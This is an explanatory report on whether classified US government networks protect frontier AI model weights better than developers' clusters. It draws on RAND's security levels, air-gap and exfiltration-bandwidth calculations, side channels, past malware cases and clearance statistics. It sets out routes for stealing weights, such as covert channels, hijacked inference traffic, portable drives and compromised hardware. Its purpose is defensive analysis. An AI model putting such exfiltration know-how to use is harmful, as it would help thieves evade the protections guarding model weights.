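# Whether classified government networks protect frontier AI weights better than developers' own clusters

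## Frontier weights, classified networks and developers' clusters

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, is stored as a set of very large files. These hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough suitable computers can run the model or change it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their weights on clusters of machines that they own or rent. Over the past two years or so, copies have also gone onto classified US government networks, which are open only to cleared people, whom the government has investigated and approved to see secret information. Whether the weights are safer there is an open question. Some people think they are, because outsiders find classified networks so hard to enter. Critics point to the very large number of cleared people who work inside. Others think weights belong in small isolated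 enclaves built for the purpose, and that it matters little whether a company or an agency owns them.

### Why a copied file is a complete theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, focused on weights because they embody nearly everything that goes into a model, including computing power, data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids the expense of developing an equal model and needs only the computing power to run it and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word) and thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

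A thief who steals weights takes a copy, so the developer still has the original but cannot recover the copy. The thief can run it outside the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove any refusals the developer built in. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly.

Location matters more for protecting weights than for protecting most of what an AI company knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later study of research secrets, contrasts weights, which a company can gather on a few guarded servers, with the techniques behind them, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The size of weights also helps a little. RAND assumed that frontier models run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block than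 a stolen memo. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on catching weights that someone smuggles out inside a model's ordinary answers, also relies on their size, and aims to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

Encryption only partly protects model weights. A developer can encrypt them on disk and in transit, and RAND's benchmarks include both measures at the lower levels. But processors need the actual numbers to answer a prompt, so the weights must be decrypted somewhere in the machine, and the machine must have a way to get the key. Security therefore depends heavily on the host administrator, the person who manages the machines that hold the weights. Administrators usually have privileged access, meaning rights to read or copy what ordinary users cannot. On a carelessly designed system, those rights are enough to take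 the weights, regardless of who trained the model or owns the building.

Confidential computing is a partial remedy in which the hardware keeps weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip. The decrypted weights are therefore confined to a smaller area, but they still exist there. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, though as of mid-2024 RAND judged it too immature for production.

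Someone who only types prompts is much less able to steal a model's weights than an administrator, because they see the model's answers but not the files that hold its weights. RAND noted that most uses of a model do not require free read access to its weights. A user can still try to imitate a model by collecting a great many of its answers, which RAND lists as a separate kind of attack. The number of people who use a model on a network, which agencies like to publicise, is therefore a poor guide to how many could steal its weights.

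### Five levels of security, five classes of attacker

Most discussions of weight security use terms from the 2024 RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. The table shortens the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full.

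| Security level | Class of attacker it should stop | Roughly what the attacker brings |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person with their own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access |
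| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources behind them |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists working years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The definition of SL5, the highest level, is more tentative than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of its corresponding class of attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still uses the five attacker classes as its reference point for weight theft.

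OC3 is an odd category for comparing government and company networks, because RAND put a disgruntled employee in the same class as a world-renowned criminal gang. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures overlap only partly. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the building, the network or the machines, whether or not they are authorised to handle weights. The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 or OC5 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired, and a foreign intelligence service that uses them makes an insider part of a much larger operation than the table's third row suggests.

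Both kinds of network can fall short under a strict reading of the scale. A classified network that keeps out every foreign hacker does not reach SL3 if an administrator can copy the weights undetected. A developer's cluster with excellent controls on its own staff may still be far from SL5 while it serves customers over the internet, because RAND did not believe in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

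Official accreditation also does not settle whether a classified network protects weights better. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to what the government requires for the most restricted kind of Top Secret information, known as Sensitive Compartmented Information, but this is one of many requirements. Others include a completely isolated network for stored weights, supervision of everyone who enters, strong limits on who may supply hardware and software, and eight independent layers of security. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a later attempt to write the level down as a standard, uses material from that community. It cites federal rules for rooms that hold compartmented information and for shielding equipment against leaking signals.

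RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels, so the upper levels should be used with caution. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are useful as names for a goal but unreliable as measurements of an actual network, and only people with inside knowledge of the network could make those measurements.

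### What "classified network" covers

The US government classifies information by the damage its disclosure would do, and it runs separate networks for different levels. The Defense Department's main network for Secret information is SIPRNet, and the main one for Top Secret compartmented information is JWICS. The usual ideal for such systems is an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks such as the internet. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories have their own classified systems.

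The Pentagon also uses labels called Impact Levels for cloud computing. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, IL5 is the highest level for sensitive but unclassified information, IL6 is the standard for classified data, and IL7 covers Top Secret and other highly sensitive national security information. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL6 as the level for secret data and IL7 as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Although the department used both labels in its own press release, in practice IL7 just means "above Secret" and gives outsiders little idea of which rules apply.

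An Impact Level indicates which government data a hosting environment may hold. The weights of a commercial model are a company's property, and an environment can be fit to hold war plans even if no one has decided who may copy a vendor's files. The barriers against outsiders protect both the government's data and the weights. Need-to-know rules, which the government devised for documents, may or may not extend to a model that serves the whole network.

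GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, runs at IL5, so it is not on a classified network. The department's figure of more than 1.3 million users in five months, which DefenseScoop quotes, therefore counts people on an unclassified service. Presumably, nearly all of them can use the models only through the prompt box.

Who controls the weights on a classified network depends on who runs the machines. In the simplest case, a government body owns the computer, its own workforce runs it, and the company that trained the model is a supplier. The best-documented example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Even there, the government's role is partly indirect, because a contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the Energy Department. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) describes Venado as a shared machine for researchers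 across the weapons laboratories.

In other cases a technology company hosts the model. A cloud provider sets up a group of data centres, called a region, separate from its public service, and its own security-cleared employees run it for government customers. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks this way. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) traces this to a 2024 deal with Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon Web Services, whose software platforms and cloud services hosted the model. The government's security rules apply in these cases, but the people who run the machines work for a vendor, which may not be the model's developer.

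A developer-run cluster is the set of machines on which an AI company trains and serves its models under its own security rules. The developer may own the machines or rent them. If it rents them, some of the people with physical or administrative access work for the owner. RAND assumed that frontier models must be available online around the clock, and noted that this limits how far a company can isolate them.

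The comparison depends on where the weights are moved. Moving them from a company cluster to a machine like Venado replaces both the workforce and the rules. Moving them to a cloud provider's classified region may change less than it seems, particularly if the same provider already hosts the developer's commercial copies. The classified region has no internet connection and its staff hold clearances, but much of the underlying technology may stay the same. Evidence about leaks from old government networks is therefore more relevant to the first move than to the second.

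### How the weights got there

Only the transfer of OpenAI's model files to Los Alamos has been publicly described. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft on the deployment and that researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the model.

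The delivery followed in May. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an article by the journalist Keating (2026) for the news site Vox, describes it. In a passage that van der Weij excerpted on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI representative arrives at Los Alamos with armed security, carrying the weights of the model o3 in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory's announcement that August confirms that o3 was running on Venado but leaves out how it got there. Terabytes are slow to smuggle through a monitored network connection, but they fit in hand luggage, so a defence that relies on the size of the files also has to stop people from carrying them out of the building.

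The sources differ slightly on when Venado moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (8 May 2025) describes the move as under way. On 28 August, Los Alamos wrote that it had taken place "earlier this year". Keating dates it to August, after an initial period in which researchers used the system for a wide range of science. If he is right, the o3 weights spent up to three months on a government supercomputer before it had the classified network's protections. Neither account is precise enough to settle this.

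The Pentagon meanwhile went from one supplier to many. In the summer of 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Of GenAI.mil's first suppliers, only Anthropic had models in the department's classified work at the time. In early 2026 the department and Anthropic fell out over the company's insistence on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic is contesting the designation in court.

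On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy AI on IL6 and IL7 networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and added Oracle later the same day. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalising details, and DefenseScoop could not establish which of them had full authorisation to deploy. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described the group as a mixture of proprietary model companies, infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and open-source suppliers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is nothing left to steal, and RAND makes the same point about the value of guarding individual copies. The agreements matter for weight security because they include proprietary models. A network without an outside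 connection cannot send prompts to a company's data centre, so any model used on it has to run there, and its weights have to be stored there.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael's estimate that by September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other models, with the rest due by the end of that month. By then, users of Maven, a Palantir system for military operations, had tried xAI's Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. Moving work to another model does not by itself delete the old one, and in the remarks Vincent reports, Michael did not say what had happened to the Claude weights on the machines that no longer needed them.

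The Pentagon has also not disclosed which company's weights sit on which machines, how many copies there are, or who administers the hosts. Nor has it disclosed whether those hosts use confidential computing, or whether a developer's own staff can inspect the logs of a copy on a classified network. Vincent notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces, so an answer for one system would not apply to the next. When Fortune asked about the department's plans to put AI tools on networks of every classification, an official declined to discuss the software architecture, as German reports. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a list of hosts and administrators would help a foreign intelligence service. The intelligence agencies disclose even less. In May, Breaking Defense relayed reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos,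 a model with significant abilities in cyber operations that was not then publicly available, but did not indicate where the model was running.

The dispute about classified networks involves two separate questions. The first is whether weights are harder to steal from a classified network or from a developer's cluster, given everyone who might try, from a hacker abroad to an administrator with a valid badge. The second is whether placing weights on a classified network lowers the total risk of theft. It may not, even if the classified network is more secure, because a thief needs only one copy and the developer may well keep running the same model on its own cluster.

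## The case for classified networks: strong barriers against outsiders

The argument that weights are safer on classified networks depends on three premises: foreign states are the most dangerous thieves, they mostly attack remotely over a network, and a classified network closes most of the routes a remote attacker could use. If all three are true, moving weights there from a developer's internet-connected cluster should remove much of the danger, even if the people with inside access are no more trustworthy than the developer's own staff.

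### Who makes the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he concedes that the government has had failures, but he still thinks that only the government has "the infrastructure, know-how, and competencies to protect national-defense-level secrets". He points to its power to vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison, its physical security for data centres, and the expertise of bodies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). He also cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI if it made the theft its top priority, even after a crash programme by private companies. The expert thought that only something close to a government project would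 bring the probability below ten per cent. Aschenbrenner does not explain how the expert reached this estimate.

He went further in a podcast interview the same month, quoted in *Control Plane*: "At the very least, intelligence agencies need to run security for these labs." His urgency comes largely from his forecast of human-level AI by about 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought this forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If Kannegieter is right, developers have more time to improve their clusters, but that doesn't change how today's sites compare.

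Harris and Harris (2025) make a similar case in *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for the consultancy Gladstone AI. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and former special forces operators, and concluded that all the leading American developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Readers cannot check this strong claim, because it rests largely on the judgement of unnamed people and many passages of the report are redacted.

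Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, gives an economic reason for companies to underinvest in security in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank IFP. A company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its model. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company also falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that reaching Security Level 5 would take perhaps five years of research and development. The government has already spent decades paying for secure networks for its own reasons.

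But none of these writers claims that today's classified networks are good enough. Aschenbrenner lists the general requirements of Top Secret compartmented networks as one measure among many. Harris and Harris want a newly built data centre. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they spoke to, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can "both fully utilize and defend" frontier systems against the most serious state operations. He proposes sites that the government would own and run together with private partners.

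These authors therefore support a large government role in security, which is a weaker claim than saying that weights are safer on SIPRNet or Venado. The case for existing networks also requires that they already have several of the barriers these authors ask for, and that commercial clusters usually lack them or have weaker versions.

### Foreign states and remote attacks

States are the most worrying thieves partly because of their resources. RAND collected some rough indications of their scale. The FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and American spy agencies carried out 231 such operations in 2011.

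A state can also do more with stolen weights than most criminals. Harris and Harris point out that Russia lacks the hardware and talent to train a frontier model but may well have enough hardware to run one. AI is also starting to help attackers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that groups associated with states use AI tools in their cyber operations.

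In the podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said he worried most about someone, possibly a terrorist rather than a state, using a stolen model to do something terrible. Whether the thief is a terrorist or a state makes little difference to the case for classified networks, since defences that stop a capable state should also stop most weaker attackers. Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that the distinction between state and non-state attackers is blurred, because states often train or support criminal groups.

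The premise that states mostly attack from outside is harder to establish. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, of which five depend on recruiting, coercing or placing people and seven on physical access. An attacker can attempt many of the others from abroad. Remote attacks are also attractive because they are easy to repeat and put no agent at risk of arrest.

However, a list of methods does not show how often states use each one. RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public, so the public record may be a poor sample. RAND's experts also generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Aschenbrenner himself writes that planting spies and seducing or threatening employees works at large scale but gets less publicity. States seem to attack remotely very often, but nobody outside the intelligence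 agencies can say whether most of their attacks are remote.

### What an air gap removes

To steal weights remotely, an attacker gets into one of the organisation's machines with malicious code or a stolen password, moves from there to more important machines, finds the weights and a way to decrypt them, and sends them out. The attacker usually needs a connection throughout, to see what the code has found and send it instructions.

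The SolarWinds operation, which Nevo described to Rodriguez, depended on that connection. From 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' widely used software. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers chose more than 200 for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. On each chosen network, the malware stayed inactive for about two weeks and then contacted a server on the internet for orders. A person directed each of these intrusions remotely. The hackers had about 14 months of access before anyone noticed.

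An isolated network might have installed the same update, since administrators bring updates in on disks. But the malware could not have reached the hackers' server, so they would not have known it was there. The Energy Department, which is responsible for Los Alamos, was among the victims. It said in December 2020 that it had found the malware only on business networks, and that its national security functions were unaffected.

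An air gap prevents an attacker abroad from directly reaching flaws in a cluster's software, and from easily receiving anything if someone else reaches them. It does not fix those flaws. A classified cluster may run much the same operating systems and AI libraries as a commercial one, including their undiscovered flaws, and Nevo told Rodriguez that AI software is unusually insecure even by the standards of the industry.

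The term "air gap" also exaggerates how isolated the larger networks are. SIPRNet and JWICS connect sites around the world, and their traffic travels between bases over lines the government does not fully control. NSA-approved encryption keeps this traffic separate from everyone else's, and special gateways pass selected files between networks of different classification. The networks are physically separate inside a machine room, but beyond it their separation depends on encryption and filtering. Venado presumably needs similar links, since researchers at three laboratories share it.

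### How long it takes to move two terabytes

An air gap is more useful for protecting frontier weights than for protecting most secrets because the weights are so large. Developers rarely publish the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. As an illustration, a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes (TB).

A network link of 1 gigabit per second would move a 2-terabyte file of model weights in about 4.4 hours. On an isolated network, a remote thief would have to improvise a hidden channel, for example by making a machine emit faint radio signals that a receiver outside can pick up. At 1 kilobyte per second, that channel would take about 63 years to move the same file.

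| Way out | Speed | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Fast portable drive | 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes |
| Network link | 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| Concealed radio transmitter | 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| Hidden channel | 1 kilobyte per second | 63 years |

One kilobyte per second is a generous estimate for a hidden channel. In 2016, Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University, who have built many such channels, used an ordinary USB connection as a radio transmitter and sent about 80 bytes per second. At that speed, 2 TB would take nearly 800 years. A thief could shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the transfer would take 16 years at one kilobyte per second instead of 63. To steal the full file within a year, the thief would have to sustain about 63 kilobytes per second without being discovered.

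A slow channel protects small secrets much less than it protects model weights. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long and would pass through the 1 kilobyte-per-second channel in about a thirtieth of a second. The key is useless without the encrypted weights, but someone who had stolen a backup disk containing them could use it to decrypt them and run the model. A description of a new training method would also fit through the channel easily.

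Developers can gain some of this advantage without an air gap. RAND's requirements for SL4 include hardware that limits how quickly data can leave where the weights are stored. But a cluster that serves the public must still send out a lot of data, while a classified network keeps the model's answers inside with the weights. If a public cluster returned a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, a thief who could hijack all of that traffic would have 2 TB in less than six days.

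None of this slows a thief with a portable drive, since one that holds 2 TB fits in a pocket.

### Secure rooms and stray signals

Intelligence Community Directive 705 sets the standard for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where people handle Top Secret compartmented information. A government official must approve a security plan before construction and accredit the finished room before use. The walls must muffle speech to a rated level, and any duct opening larger than 96 square inches needs bars to stop people from crawling through. The room must have alarms, with guards who can respond within a set time, and people normally leave their phones outside. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes sites with thick concrete walls, armed guards and zones where staff may not bring in even a fitness tracker.

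These rules remove some of the ways around an air gap. A phone has a radio, a camera, a microphone and a lot of storage. Nevo told Rodriguez about a 2023 paper in which researchers used a phone's microphone to work out a password from the sound of typing on a nearby computer. A ban on phones prevents that attack and removes the simplest way of carrying files out.

Not every classified network gets this protection, because the government allows Secret networks such as SIPRNet in rooms that meet less demanding standards. Weights at IL6, the Pentagon's level for Secret data, may therefore have weaker physical protection than people expect of a classified network, unless the operator has chosen to exceed those standards.

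Companies can also use SCIFs. Defence contractors already run accredited ones sponsored by government agencies. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an opinion piece on the forum LessWrong, proposes SCIFs and locked-down computers for people who study or audit frontier models. However, AI Frontiers expects a national AI project to need more security than most SCIFs offer.

Shielding limits the signals that computers give off. Electronic equipment leaks radio waves, sound and vibration, and its power use varies with its workload. An eavesdropper who measures these effects can sometimes reconstruct the data being processed. Governments call both these attacks and the defences against them TEMPEST.

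Nevo gave Rodriguez the example of RSA, a common form of encryption. RSA raises one number to the power of another, secret number, which a computer does efficiently through a series of squarings and multiplications. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so someone who records the computer's electricity use can work out the sequence of operations, and from it the secret number, within minutes.

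Harris and Harris saw a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. A model's architecture contains much less information than its weights. The usual view is that leaked signals carry too little information for anyone to steal weights through them, which agrees with the calculation above. Harris and Harris think it plausible that some states can steal weights this way under certain conditions, but they redacted the part of the passage that might explain why.

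They list the standard defences as metal shielding, a guarded zone around the equipment, distance between ventilation ducts and sensitive machines, fibre-optic cable in place of copper, and isolation of the most important components. They say builders have to plan for these from the start, because existing data centres cannot be altered to meet the standard. If so, a developer cannot quickly add this barrier to a cluster it already uses. The same difficulty could affect a government building not designed for AI hardware, since every power cable and cooling pipe that enters a shielded room is a possible path for signals.

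Harris and Harris also connect theft with sabotage. A special forces operator told them that an attacker could disable a $2 billion data centre for less than $20,000, and the site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. A developer that lost its best-defended site might have to move its work, including the weights, to a less secure one. Military bases and weapons laboratories have armed guards, and the government would treat an attack on them as an attack on the state. This may deter sabotage better than a commercial site's fence does.

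### Vetting and monitoring

A spy service that cannot get in remotely may try to place someone on the staff. Clearance investigations are meant to catch such people. Applicants fill in a questionnaire about their past addresses and jobs, foreign travel, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use and criminal record, and deliberately lying on it is a crime. Investigators check the answers against FBI files, court records and other agencies' records, and interview people who know the applicant. Some agencies also require a polygraph test, which federal law forbids most private employers to use. Automated checks continue after the clearance is granted and can report a new arrest or serious debts.

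Of these sources, the intelligence agencies' own files are probably the most valuable for catching a spy. If an applicant's name has come up in an intercepted message or an informant's report, the government may know about it, but a company's personnel department will not. Harris and Harris add that private employers who fire people over background checks risk wrongful termination lawsuits, and they want an executive order to protect developers from this. Nevo also thinks employment law may need exceptions for AI staff, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent.

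Yet Harris and Harris severely criticise the clearance system. National security and intelligence professionals told them that Top Secret vetting is too slow and ignores useful information, including public online material and data that companies collect from phones and advertising. An expert in background checks said that vetting may miss a criminal record in one county once the person has moved across the country. Harris and Harris think that a good private provider could do better and faster, and on that basis they would accept data centre staff without formal clearances. This undercuts one supposed advantage of government custody, because clearance investigators can see secret records that private firms cannot but may still miss public ones.

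The investigations have also given spies something to steal. Aschenbrenner's list of successful state hacking operations includes the theft of some 22 million clearance files from the government's Office of Personnel Management. The office kept the files on unclassified systems, so the theft does not show that hackers can enter classified networks. But a foreign intelligence service probably learned much from it about who had clearances and which of them had debts or relatives abroad.

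Clearances normally go only to US citizens. A senior researcher at a leading developer told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers there were born abroad. Some will have become citizens, but many of the people who know a model best would need special permission to look after it on a classified network. The citizenship rule reduces the number of people with access whom a foreign government can pressure through relatives at home. It also leaves the model to people who know it less well and may be slower to notice when something is wrong.

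Since 2012, national standards have required agencies to monitor what individual users do on classified networks, and a later directive specifies that the tools must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and keep copies of files. Users have to agree to this before they log in. Monitoring helps against outsiders as well as disloyal staff, since a hacker with a stolen password tends to open files that the password's owner never uses. Many companies monitor their own machines too, but Harris and Harris describe a strong cultural aversion to such measures among AI developers, and they admit that monitoring slows research and annoys researchers. Monitoring has a mixed record against cleared people who set out to steal secrets.

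### Secret knowledge about attackers

A defender who knows how a spy service operates can look for its methods before they become public. Harris and Harris write that states have more advanced techniques than data centre operators, chip designers and AI developers can know about, because the details are classified. They found that developers did not receive regular threat intelligence about who is attacking and how. People who run classified networks can receive it as part of their work.

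This is probably a real advantage, though outsiders cannot measure it. It is also the easiest one for the government to share without moving any weights. Harris and Harris want the government to brief developers regularly, declassify useful warnings faster, and have the NSA work directly with developers on their software. Nevo proposes quicker clearances for key company staff so that they can read the secret material, and quarterly exercises in which government hackers attack important AI systems and companies have to fix the flaws the hackers find. If the government did all this, developers would gain much of the benefit while keeping control of their clusters.

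### Air gaps that attackers have crossed

The most common objection to relying on air gaps is that attackers have crossed them. In 2008, malware known as agent.btz spread through the networks of US Central Command, including classified ones. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that the infection began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware copied itself onto other drives used with infected machines, and so reached networks with no direct internet connection. The Pentagon then banned flash drives for more than a year.

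The second famous case is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems were isolated from the internet, and two accounts describe people getting the malware across that gap. The security company Symantec traced the known infections back to five Iranian organisations, and the usual explanation is that contractors unknowingly carried the malware into the plant. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped an early version get in.

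These cases show that malicious code can cross an air gap, but they are much weaker evidence that model weights could be taken out across one. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte, so a 2 TB model is roughly four million times as large. Stuxnet's makers also wrote the whole plan of attack into the code, because they could not count on sending it instructions later. That works for sabotage, where the attacker doesn't need to get any data out.

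Agent.btz is closer to a theft, because its purpose was espionage. According to Ellen Nakashima's 2011 account in *The Washington Post*, it needed instructions from outside before it could steal files, and NSA analysts discovered it through its attempts to make contact. Public accounts don't establish whether any classified files got out. Researchers at Kaspersky, another security company, found that it wrote a small file of logs onto each flash drive, and that file could have carried information back to a connected computer. The drives could therefore move data in both directions, in amounts limited by their size and the number of trips people made.

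Removable media have since grown in capacity, and new versions of a model on an isolated network have to arrive on drives large enough to hold the whole file, as the o3 weights did at Los Alamos. Software updates may also arrive on drives. Any drive large enough to bring the weights in could also be used to carry them out. It would be sensible to destroy such drives on site, but the Pentagon and the laboratories have not said publicly what they do with them.

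Small devices are a problem too. Nevo told Rodriguez that people had repeatedly plugged stray USB sticks into computers at American nuclear sites. He also described a USB cable, on sale for $180, containing a hidden device that lets an attacker control the computer wirelessly. He did not know whether anyone had used one in a real attack. Such a transmitter creates the connection that the air gap was supposed to remove, and if it could sustain 10 megabits per second, it would send out 2 TB in under three weeks. The main protections are shielded walls, a guarded zone and regular searches for devices, so an air-gapped network without them is much less secure than the 63-year figure implies.

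Suppliers can also bring malicious hardware inside. Harris and Harris are particularly worried about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power. They keep working when the server is off, and they can read the basic software that starts the machine. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of them. Classified and commercial clusters buy AI hardware from the same few manufacturers, so the government faces this risk even in its own buildings. An altered chip on an isolated network could still do serious damage, or copy files to any drive that someone connects, but it would have trouble sending terabytes of data to its makers.

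The links between sites could carry terabytes. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even private fibre-optic lines between data centres are highly vulnerable to established techniques that states keep secret. Encryption makes the data on a tapped line unreadable, but if it fails, or if someone has taken over the equipment at one end, a fast link could carry a model out in hours. A network with few sites and slow links would be safer but less convenient for users at other sites.

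Insiders remain a threat. A state that cannot reach the machines from abroad has more reason to recruit someone who can, and an air gap does not stop an administrator who has half an hour to copy the weights onto a portable drive. Searches, monitoring and vetting may stop that person, but they have to work across a very large cleared workforce.

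## The case against: many cleared people with privileged access

The main objection to keeping weights on classified networks is that an air gap does not stop people who already work inside it, such as administrators whose badges get them past the guards and alarms. Critics think the US government has given too many people this access. They add that the agencies holding the weights did not build the models and may care more about other secrets. They also say that a foreign spy service has had personal files on cleared people for more than a decade. If the critics are right, moving weights to a classified network makes theft harder for a hacker abroad but easier for a disloyal or blackmailed technician.

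### How many people are cleared

The government counts cleared people in two ways. People are eligible once they have passed an investigation, but they have access only while they hold a job that requires classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance system, gives both counts by clearance level and type of employer in its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). The table shows how many people had access on 1 October 2019.

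| Employer | Confidential or Secret | Top Secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, including the military | 1,090,170 | 605,579 | 1,695,749 |
| Contractors | 472,398 | 472,576 | 944,974 |
| Other | 135,230 | 173,803 | 309,033 |
| Total | 1,697,798 | 1,251,958 | 2,949,756 |

Another 1,294,181 people were eligible but had no current access, which brings the total to 4,243,937. The "other" row is mostly people from a database that does not distinguish government staff from contractors. Without that row, contractors made up 44 per cent of people with Top Secret access and 30 per cent of those at the lower levels.

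These figures are seven years old, though the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a primer for Congress, still relied on counts from 2019. A newer series also separates access from eligibility, but it covers only the Pentagon. By early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, the department had about 5.5 million eligible people, of whom 2.2 to 2.4 million had access, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. The data come from the Performance Accountability Council, the government body in charge of vetting reform. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) explains that the series includes people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, and that it omits the NSA and three other intelligence agencies, so it is not comparable with the 2019 count.

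None of these numbers is very reliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for spring 2024, including numbers of clearance holders. It found 191 inaccurate or incomplete, and most of the inaccurate ones were off by 50 per cent or more. This does not mean that the national total is off by half, but the last few digits in the table are not meaningful.

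Clearance counts can also overstate the number of people with accounts on a particular network. When WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables taken from SIPRNet in 2010, press reports said roughly 2.5 to 3 million people had access to the network. That looks like an estimate of how many people had the right clearance, and far fewer may have had accounts. Administrators are a far smaller group. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, told Congress in June 2013 that his agency had about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors. Two months later he said he planned to cut that number by about 90 per cent by automating their work.

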